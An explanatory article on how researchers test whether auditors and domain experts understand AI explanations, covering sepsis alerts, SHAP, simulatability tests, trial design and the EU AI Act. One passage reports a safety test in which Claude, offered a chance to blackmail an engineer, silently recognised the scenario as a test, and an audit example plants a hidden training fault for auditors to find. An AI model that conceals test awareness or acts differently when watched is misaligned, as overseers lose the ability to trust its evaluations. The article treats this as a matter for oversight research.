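# Testing whether auditors and domain experts understand AI models' explanations

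## What it means to understand a model's explanation

In explainable AI research, an explanation is any material given to people to account for a model's output, such as a table of scores or a paragraph the model itself wrote. People need explanations because engineers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Auditors, clinicians and other experts then have to read the explanations, and researchers test whether these readers understand them.

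Nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego began acting on such explanations in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the model they used, called COMPOSER. Every hour, it uses each patient's laboratory results, vital signs and history to estimate the risk that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will set in within the next four hours. If the risk is high when a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert appears with the model's top reasons. The nurse then responds that no infection is suspected, that treatment or workup is already in progress, or that they will notify a physician immediately. In earlier work, about one in five alerts at this threshold was correct. In the statistical analysis, the expected wait from triage to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given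 burden of illness was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection, though part of that gap may come from how ill the patient looked.

After the alerts began, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers would have expected without the alerts. This suggests that the system as a whole helped, but the study can't show whether the listed reasons did, because it had no group of nurses who received the alerts without the reasons.

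### Kinds of explanation

COMPOSER's list of reasons is one of five kinds of explanation that auditors and experts commonly meet.

- Feature attributions give each input a score for its share in the output. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, the ratio of two blood proteins accounts for +0.31 of one patient's predicted mortality of 0.84.
- Labelled internal features come from inside the network. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the network's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output) into components, and researchers name the components afterwards by inspection. An invented example: "component 20,417, signs of infection, strongly active on the word *chills*".
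- Reasoning text is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer: "Fever, low blood pressure, lactate 4.1, so sepsis is likely."
- A self-explanation is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer: "I flagged this patient mainly because of her lactate."
- Machine translations of internal activity turn activations directly into sentences. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a translation made partway through a couplet already names "rabbit" as the rhyme that the company's model Claude will use.

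These kinds ask for different knowledge. Feature attribution was the most popular among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed for *Position* (2026), and its bar charts look simple. But the scores have a technical meaning. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's features one at a time, records how far the prediction moves when a given feature arrives, and averages that movement over all the orders in which the features could arrive. The scores then add up to the prediction:

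f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the prediction for this patient, φ₀ is the average prediction and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The protein ratio's score of +0.31 is therefore its contribution to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. It is not a 31% probability, and it does not show that lowering the protein ratio would lower the patient's risk.

A translation into English needs no such key, but people may still find it hard to understand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close rebuild, with no human involved in the scoring, so the descriptions could in principle drift into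 wording that helps the second copy but confuses people. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the developers guard against this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that preceded each activation.

### Faithful, plausible, understood, verifiable

People who praise an explanation may mean any of four things. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a reader. A reader comprehends it if they can tell correctly what it does and doesn't imply about the model, and can verify it if they have the means to judge whether it is correct. An explanation can meet any of the first three criteria without meeting the next one.

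An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. A sepsis model might learn from old records that patients whose blood was drawn at 3 a.m. tend to be very ill, and then give "time of blood test" as its top reason. That explanation would be accurate about the model, but a nurse would find it absurd. As Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues put it in *XALIGN* (2026), an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model.

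Researchers can test faithfulness without asking any reader. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a seminar of explainability researchers, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) suggest altering the parts of the input that the explanation names and checking whether the output changes, though they note that the right test depends heavily on the type of explanation. What an explanation should be faithful to is also less settled than the definition suggests. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compared three attribution methods with decision rules extracted from the same model and found that the attributions and rules diverged in places, on both credit and weather data.

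When physicians read a model's explanation, probably the most common mistake is to find it plausible without understanding it. A physician who sees a marker of inflammation at the top of a list of features will find that plausible, because inflammation goes with sepsis, and may then conclude that treatment should target the marker, which its score doesn't support. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care sepsis, found that top-ranked features were often clinically plausible. It warns that a high lactate or a large dose of a blood-pressure drug may reflect how ill the patient already is, or the treatment already under way.

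Readers may not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. Stumpf and colleagues therefore separate perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can capture, from actual understanding, which needs questions with right answers. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) measured both confidence and accuracy. They showed 455 participants heatmaps, images in which colour marks the regions that contributed to a model's classification, and asked them 16 questions. Average confidence was 73% and average accuracy 51%. Participants picked about 70% of the items they should have picked and about 67% of those they should not have, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

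Labarta and colleagues also break understanding into three steps that can fail separately. The reader has to perceive the explanation, then comprehend its structure, then interpret it as information about the model. A heatmap in overlapping pastels fails at the first step, and a decision tree with more than twenty nested branches fails at the second. The sentence "Model output reflects input patterns" is legible and easy to read, but it fails at the third step because it gives the reader no information about the model.

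Readers can often understand a translation of a model's internal activity without being able to verify it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It did not, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the scenario was a test, but the translation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anyone can understand that sentence, but reading it closely can't establish whether it is faithful to Claude's internal reasoning. Anthropic reports that the translations sometimes invent details about the text Claude was given, which a reader can catch by looking at the text, and that claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

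The four properties don't build on one another in order, though. A later laboratory result may confirm the infection for a nurse who never looked at the reasons. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, whose talk appears in the report by Stumpf and colleagues, defends explanations that show why a conclusion is valid without necessarily reflecting what the model did. A physician could check every step of such an explanation to find out whether the answer is right, but would be misled by taking it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

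### Simulatability and cognitive load

Researchers can't observe comprehension directly, so they need a behaviour to score, and one candidate is predicting the model's outputs. Simulatability is how well a reader can do this with the help of the model's explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes tasks that measure it. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and has to state what the model will output, whether or not that output is true. If the sepsis model wrongly rates a septic patient as low-risk, the correct answer is "low". In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

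The raw score can overstate how much an explanation helps, because physicians can predict many of a medical model's outputs from their medical knowledge alone. If physicians predict 70% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 75% with it (invented figures), the explanation has added five percentage points to their accuracy.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory. Equally faithful explanations can differ greatly in load. A reader can trace a five-layer decision tree in one pass but will lose track in one with dozens of branches. Load also depends on the reader and the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim list expertise and available time among the factors that probably determine what kind of explanation a task needs, and they contrast a bedside decision with the work of a scientist who can spend hours on a model's output. An explanation that readers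 understand at a desk may therefore fail on a hospital ward, so studies record load separately from understanding, often with questionnaires such as NASA-TLX.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is.

| Level | Readers | Task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task, or part of it | Physicians diagnose patients with the explanation to hand |
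| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output from an explanation |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal proxy | A program measures how few features an explanation uses |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence and cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that these tests use a demanding baseline, namely how well people do with human-written explanations. Human-grounded tests draw on a larger and cheaper pool of participants, but their value depends on how closely the simplified task resembles the real one. Functionally grounded tests make most sense once experiments on people have shown that the proxy tracks something readers can do. For example, fewer features may well make an explanation easier to use, but researchers need to check this with people before using the number of features as a proxy.

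Studies don't always fit the table. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, had hoped to run an application-grounded evaluation of an early-warning system for heart failure. The prototype was not yet in use, so they interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of a single patient's risk score. Most preferred SHAP because they found its graph intuitive. The participants were the right experts and the data came from a real patient, but they had no decision to make, and preferring a graph is weak evidence of understanding it.

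Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and the researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. The keyword filter must have missed some studies, since a paper can include one without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues respond that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

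Moshkovitz and colleagues used a different method and got a higher figure than 0.7%. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, 11% of which sought feedback from healthcare professionals. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, and about 10% is a more believable estimate for the better-known venues.

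Existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some studies relied on two or three experts or only asked people whether they found the method explainable. In a survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% judged explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which checks plausibility, and 12% ran user studies.

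### Auditors and domain experts

A domain expert, trained in the subject the model is used for, usually has one case to decide. Stumpf and colleagues outline a study in which a single intensive-care bed has opened and a nurse must choose which of ten patients to admit, first alone and then with the model's urgency ranking and an explanation. The study would measure whether the nurse picks the right patient, follows the ranking when it is right, and departs from it when it is wrong. Testing whether the nurse understands the model would be optional.

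An auditor examines a model for faults on behalf of its developer, a regulator or the public, and has to assess the whole system. An auditor of a hiring model might ask whether applicants' sex affects who gets an interview. An explanation of one applicant's result can raise the suspicion that it does, but can't settle the question. For audits, Stumpf and colleagues therefore replace decision performance and reliance with measures of the auditor's actual understanding, the faithfulness and stability of the explanations, and how many cases the explanations cover. They also keep the auditor's self-reported trust as a measure, though it seems a poor guide to whether an audit has found anything.

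Auditors and domain experts also bring different knowledge. A nurse who knows what sepsis looks like may never have heard of a SHAP value, while an auditor may know exactly how the model produces its score but not whether the score makes medical sense. There is little direct evidence on this. In the expert evaluation by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, the one participant without a background in explainability found it harder to relate rules to attributions, but the study had only three participants.

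Auditors also don't have to trust any single explanation. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in translations of Claude's activations and try to corroborate their findings with independent methods. The nurse has a chart open and has to respond to the alert. If the top reason for the alert is the 3 a.m. blood test, the nurse may reasonably discount that reason and look at the patient, but for the auditor it is evidence of a fault that could affect every patient the model scores.

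## Choosing the decision, the readers and the cases to test

The same explanation might help a nurse decide about one patient but not help an auditor decide whether to report a fault, so researchers need to choose which decision to test before they recruit anyone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) base their evaluation method on this idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They first calculate how much an explanation could improve people's scores on a specified decision, then measure how much it does.

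### The best score anyone could reach

In the paper's running example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. To set up the decision problem, Guo and colleagues specify the possible actions (biopsy or no biopsy), the unknown state (whether the patient has the disease), a score for each combination of action and state, and the probabilities that connect the state to what the physician can see. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way, a value they picked for illustration. Under this scoring, the physician should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

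They then calculate two expected scores for an ideal reasoner, who knows all the probabilities, updates perfectly on evidence and always takes the action with the highest expected score. R₀ is the score with no information about the individual patient, and Rₓ is the score with all the patient's features.

possible gain = Rₓ − R₀

For example, suppose that 40% of patients have an X-ray that implies an 80% chance of disease, and the other 60% have one that implies a 10% chance. Overall, 38% of patients have the disease, so without the X-rays the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which scores 0.5. With the X-rays, the best policy is to order biopsies only for the high-risk group, which scores (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.62, a possible gain of 0.12.

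Guo and colleagues also calculated a gain of about 0.12 on real hospital records with chest X-rays. That is roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so there was room for an explanation to help. If the gain had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much with this decision, and a trial would hardly have been worth running.

No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the records would appear to get every patient right, and the estimated ceiling would be too high. To avoid this, the researchers group similar records together and check the score on patients they held back. The ceiling may instead be too low if physicians can see something that the records lack, such as how ill the patient looks. To test for this, the researchers add the physicians' decisions to the features. If the ideal reasoner's score goes up, the physicians must have known something extra,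 and the higher score becomes the ceiling.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

The formula for the possible gain doesn't mention the explanation at all. This follows from how explanations work. A method such as SHAP computes its scores from the patient's features and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction could work out the explanation without seeing it, so seeing it can't change the reasoner's beliefs:

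p(disease | features, prediction, explanation) = p(disease | features, prediction)

The same beliefs lead to the same action and the same score. By the same argument, the model's prediction also cannot improve the score of an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

A physician with forty laboratory values to read in a few minutes can easily overlook the one that matters, and an explanation that points to it may change the decision. Anyone who shows a physician an explanation is therefore assuming that the physician fails to use some of the information already in the chart. Researchers can check that assumption before they test the explanation.

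### What readers miss, and what the explanation changes

To find out what readers miss, Guo and colleagues collect decisions from people who don't have the explanation. They then calculate Rₕ, the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions.

missed by readers = Rₓ − Rₕ

Rₕ measures the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. If a physician orders too many biopsies but orders them more often for sick patients, the ideal reasoner can correct for the excess. In the biopsy example, the missed part was about 0.12, nearly all of the possible gain. This isn't evidence about physicians, because the researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying fixed rules to radiology reports.

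They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the explanation alone, without the patient's features. They compared two feature-scoring methods, SHAP and LIME, with two kinds of example: the most similar patient who received the same prediction from the model, and the most similar patient who received a different one. The examples were more informative than the feature scores, but all four fell far short of 0.12, so a physician would still have to read the patient's chart.

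The last quantity is the causal effect of showing the explanation. Researchers randomly assign readers to see it or not, and subtract the average score without it from the average score with it. The effect can be negative. It can also be larger than the possible gain, if readers without the explanation do worse than they would by giving the same answer to every case. Guo and colleagues treat an effect that large as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling readers the base rate might have helped just as much.

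They applied the method to two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the information available, and heatmaps highlighting words in the review raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations had almost nothing to add to what people's decisions already contained, and they changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. A pilot without explanations would have predicted this result.

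In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, and the confidence interval overlaps with the one for the real heatmaps. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is deceptive, so much of the 10-point gain from the real heatmaps may have come from something other than the content of the explanation, perhaps closer reading. A trial that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't detect this, but adding a third group that sees a scrambled explanation would.

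Guo and colleagues disagree with researchers who hold that explanations improve decisions only when readers can use them to verify the model's answer. For example, a notice that the model is often wrong would not let a physician verify any particular answer, but it could still improve decisions by prompting physicians to rely more on their own knowledge.

### An audit with internal features

Their audit example is a simpler version of audits in which people search a model for a planted fault. The researchers trained two language models on online comments but included toxic comments in only one model's training data. The reader sees an input and the one to five internal features that mattered most, and has to say whether the model was trained on toxic comments.

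The argument about ideal reasoners doesn't fully apply to this case. It assumes that the reader could work out the explanation from the input and the prediction. But here the unknown is the model itself, and two models can respond to the same input with different internal features. Even an ideal reasoner can therefore learn something new from the features.

For the ideal reasoner, the value of the explanation rose up to three features and then levelled off. The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of human readers. Seeing one or two features did not improve its accuracy. Three features improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. The model's accuracy therefore kept rising with the fourth and fifth features, although they added almost no information, and it remained well below the ceiling. Guo and colleagues conclude that readers may need training to use the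 information already in the explanation. This is plausible for human auditors too, but the experiment can't establish it.

Real audits are harder to fit into the framework because it requires a right answer for every case and a score for every mistake, and an auditor often doesn't know in advance what kind of fault to look for. Guo and colleagues sketch one solution, in which the auditor names the bias in a model's training data and scores 1 if correct, but this works only if somebody already knows what the bias is. If people disagree about the scoring, the researchers recommend repeating the calculation over a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case.

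### What EU law requires people to interpret

The European Union's AI Act also ties explanations to their use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The instructions must be comprehensible to them and, where applicable, include information that helps them interpret the output.

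*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, is about the individuals who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
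- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Neither article prescribes a test of understanding or a pass mark. But the word "correctly" implies that interpretations can be wrong, and a trial built around a decision could show whether nurses interpret the output correctly and override it when they should.

These requirements do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A sepsis model regulated as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

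### Choosing the readers

Article 14 suggests that researchers should test the people who will do the overseeing. If nurses will respond to the alerts, a trial with medical students or paid online participants doesn't measure how well the explanations work for nurses. Laypeople miss more of what is in a chart, so an explanation could help them more, but they may lack the knowledge to use it. These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers can't simply adjust laypeople's results to predict how nurses would do. Laypeople can still help find basic problems, such as an unreadable chart.

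Expertise also affects how people rate explanations. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a system that answers plain-language questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which ones respond to dogs. Beginners, intermediates and experts rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. The averages were:

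| Network explained | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator of face images | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Image classifier | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

The gap was wider on some questions. For the image classifier, beginners rated the trustworthiness of the answers at 4.43 and experts at 3.60. A developer who tested the system only on beginners would get a more favorable result than one who tested it on experts.

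But only nine people rated each system, an average of three per level, and they barely agreed. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none, averaged 0.07 for one system and 0.06 for the other. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts applying stricter standards, and point out that two raters' scores were within one point of each other more than three-quarters of the time. That closeness is weak evidence of agreement, since raters who mostly give fours will usually score within a point of each other whatever they are rating. We also can't tell whether the experts were better at spotting wrong answers or just harsher, because that would require ratings of answers with known errors.

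Researchers who recruit experts need to say who counts as one. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, accepted practising physicians with at least two months' experience in an adult intensive-care unit, some of it within the last six months. It also recorded seniority and found that 21% of the 38 participants had some experience of AI research. Such experience is worth recording because physicians who have it may read a SHAP chart quite differently from their colleagues.

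The training readers receive also affects what a trial measures. Sheybani, O'Neal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, studied a blood test, not an AI explanation, but their design is a useful model for explanation trials. They asked 52 emergency clinicians to diagnose 20 written cases each, ten without the test result and ten with it. Before starting, the clinicians attended a 45-minute session, read the study protocol and watched a 23-minute video on how the test works and how accurate it is. Without such training, a trial mostly measures how people cope with an unfamiliar display, but if they get much more training than a hospital would provide, it no longer measures how clinicians on the ward would perform.

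The fixed order of that study is a weakness. Every clinician did the ten cases without the result, watched the video again, then did the ten cases with the result. Any improvement could have come partly from practice or from the second viewing. Randomising the order would have helped with practice, but clinicians who saw the results first couldn't have unlearned what the test picks up on before doing the cases without them. Explanations may also teach people how the model works, so it is safer to give each clinician only one version.

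*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of things to report about an audit, including the auditors' expertise and track record, how they were chosen, who paid them, and what access, time and computing power they had. Of the 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems reviewed in the paper, 12 gave details of the evaluators' expertise and only 3 described their background. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive), the reports averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The same list works for tests of explanations if researchers add the training that readers received and their experience with similar models. If readers worry about privacy, researchers can report these details for the group as a whole.

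### Establishing the right answer

Scoring a decision requires a right answer, which is hard to establish for sepsis. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, sent five written cases to physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists, and 94 responded. The cases described each patient's whole hospital stay, so physicians didn't have to predict what would happen next. Agreement was still poor, with a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One case was meant to be unmistakable, and almost everyone diagnosed septic shock. Excluding that case, kappa fell to 0.11. For a patient with suspected pneumonia and heart failure, 34% of physicians diagnosed septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident in applying the definitions agreed no better than the rest.

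If researchers take one physician's diagnosis as the truth, they will mark many reasonable answers as mistakes. Sheybani and colleagues instead used a rule that counted a patient as having sepsis if an infection was present and a standard score of organ failure rose by at least two points within three days. For at least a quarter of the cases at each site, a physician who did not know the blood test's result then reviewed the records, and the physician's diagnosis replaced the one based on the rule.

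Another option is to have a panel decide the correct answer. For *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables*, three expert physicians who had not treated the patients each diagnosed them independently from the same records. They did not see the result of the test under study, so it could not influence their diagnoses. However, they saw the patients' vital signs, which the study also assessed as a way to identify sepsis. Because the panel had used the vital signs to make its diagnoses, the study could overstate how accurate they are.

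This problem, known as incorporation bias, is worse for an AI model because its inputs are mostly the same vital signs and laboratory values that a panel would read. Researchers can reduce it by giving the panel later evidence that the model never had, such as culture results and the patient's response to treatment. They can also drop cases on which the panel disagrees, but this makes the test easier than real work on the ward. A reasonable compromise is to keep the disputed cases, have readers judge them, and report those results separately from the main score.

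### Why to include many model errors

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients. In a random sample of 20 cases, it will be wrong in about two, and a clinician who always agrees with it will score about 90%. Researchers can learn very little from such a sample about whether the explanation helps clinicians catch mistakes. If the model is wrong in half the cases, a clinician who always agrees and one who always disagrees will both score 50%.

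Sheybani and colleagues' blood test sorts patients into three bands of sepsis risk. They sampled cases without regard to whether the test had been right, so its errors appeared at their natural rate. As a result, only 16 of the 520 diagnoses that clinicians made after seeing its result were of septic patients whom the test had put in the lowest band. That is too few to tell whether clinicians can catch the test's most dangerous mistake.

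Their figures also show that an average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Across the lowest and highest bands combined, clinicians correctly ruled out sepsis in 77% of the patients who didn't have it, with or without the test result. But when clinicians saw a result in the highest band, they diagnosed sepsis 92% of the time, although only 64% of those patients had it. They must therefore have diagnosed sepsis in at least three-quarters of the highest-band patients who didn't have it. This is defensible, because most patients in that band had sepsis and missing it is worse than overtreating it. But it suggests that clinicians seldom used the rest of the chart to overrule a high result, and improvement in the lowest band seems to have hidden this in the average.

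If a test includes many model errors, readers may notice that the model is unreliable and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The overall score also no longer predicts performance on the ward. Suppose clinicians judge 80% of cases correctly when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong (invented figures). They would score 60% on a test split evenly between the two, but 76% with a model that is right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of case separately and reweight the scores if they want a forecast. Reweighting can't undo the extra suspicion, which is one reason to compare two groups who face the same mix of cases.

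### An invented sepsis trial

The following trial and its numbers are invented. A hospital has a model that rates patients as being at high or low risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. The hospital wants to know whether an explanation panel, which lists the model's top reasons, helps clinicians judge when to believe the rating.

The hospital recruits emergency nurses and physicians who would see the alerts at work, and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. Both groups see a summary of the patient's chart and the model's rating, and one group also sees the panel. Each clinician judges 20 cases, drawn from a larger pool, and either accepts or rejects the rating. The model is right in ten cases and wrong in ten. Five of the errors are false alarms and five are missed cases of sepsis, and the correct ratings are also split evenly between high and low. A high rating is therefore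 no more likely to be right than a low one, so clinicians can beat 50% only by using the chart or the panel. The hospital tells both groups beforehand that the set contains more errors than they would see on the ward, but not how many.

In a pilot without the panel, clinicians judge 60% of cases correctly. The hospital decides that the panel would be worth having if it raised this to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists (80% power), and a 5% chance of announcing a difference if there is none (5% significance). The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each condition is

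n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance. With 0.60 and 0.70, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 354.

Some clinicians are better than others, so 20 judgements from one clinician are less informative than one each from 20 clinicians. The trial therefore needs more than the 18 clinicians per condition obtained by dividing 354 by 20. The 354 judgements must first be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same clinician. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the trial needs about 690 judgements per condition. That requires 35 clinicians per condition, or 70 in all.

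The number of clinicians needed depends heavily on ρ, which the hospital can only estimate roughly from a pilot. At 0.10 it needs 52 clinicians per condition, and at 0.20 it needs 85. Doubling the cases each clinician judges from 20 to 40 doesn't halve the number of clinicians needed. With ρ at 0.05, the trial still needs 27 per condition, and they would be more tired by the end. The formula also ignores that some cases are harder than others for everybody, so the hospital draws each clinician's cases from a pool instead of giving everyone the same 20.

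Recruiting 70 clinicians is difficult, and many studies use fewer. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded the eye movements of 19 physicians and reports that this was too few to detect a difference in attention to explanations. Even 70 may not be enough to test whether the panel helps clinicians reject the model's mistakes, the question that matters most to patients, because each clinician sees only ten of those mistakes. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% on the wrong cases alone, again with ρ at 0.05, the hospital would need 52 clinicians per condition, so it should decide before recruiting whether that is the result it wants to report.

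## Testing whether readers can predict the model

In a prediction test, the clinicians from the invented trial would predict the model's rating instead of deciding whether to believe it. If a nurse has learned from an explanation how a sepsis model works, the nurse should be able to predict, at least roughly, how it will rate the next patient. Researchers can score that prediction by running the model, so they don't need a panel to decide whether the patient had sepsis.

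### How the tests work

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed procedures for forward and counterfactual simulation that later researchers have adapted. Their forward test has four steps:

1. Readers study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
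3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs a second time.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a form of counterfactual simulation in which readers find a change to the input that would alter the model's output. Hase and Bansal make the change themselves and ask readers to predict the result, which is easier to score. Readers see the original input, the correct answer, the model's output and the edited input. They predict the model's output for the edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. For example, a nurse might see a patient whom the model rated as high-risk and predict how it would rate the same patient with a lactate of 1.5 instead of 4.1.

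In both tests, the score is the difference between the two rounds:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The round without explanations shows how well readers can already predict the model. In that round, Hase and Bansal's participants predicted correctly about 63% of the time on one dataset and 71% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. However, the round with explanations always comes second, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same questions twice. A control group that repeats the questions without explanations would measure that part.

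Readers also need clear instructions to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a language model's answers under the name "robot", and the guidelines told them to guess the robot's answer even if they thought the robot was wrong or unreasonable. They had to choose yes or no every time, and if they couldn't predict the answer, they were to give the lowest confidence rating and write that they were guessing. Requiring a guess matters because an explanation that covers very few cases would look good if readers skipped all the others.

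### Early tests on small classifiers

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about small neural networks, some of which classified movie reviews as positive or negative, while others predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives weights to the features that mattered most for one input.
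- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the output very likely.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case.
- Decision boundary shows a series of edits that would flip the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the gain for each in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
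| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

The first two columns of results and the last two split the same predictions in different ways. Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, about one would exclude zero by chance, so the evidence that any particular method helps is weak. But the intervals are so wide that a useful gain could easily have gone undetected.

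All five estimates are positive in the counterfactual test, but they average about zero in the forward test. Memory may explain some of the difference, because readers had the explanation in front of them in the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned from 16 earlier explanations in the forward test. Some said this was difficult.

One of the review questions shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Readers had to predict its rating of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", which gave readers no basis for predicting the rating of a review without that word. LIME listed all three changed words, but with weights so small that readers had no reason to expect a different rating. Only 7 of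 13 readers correctly predicted the negative rating after seeing explanations.

Hase and Bansal also asked readers to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether readers then answered correctly. On movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

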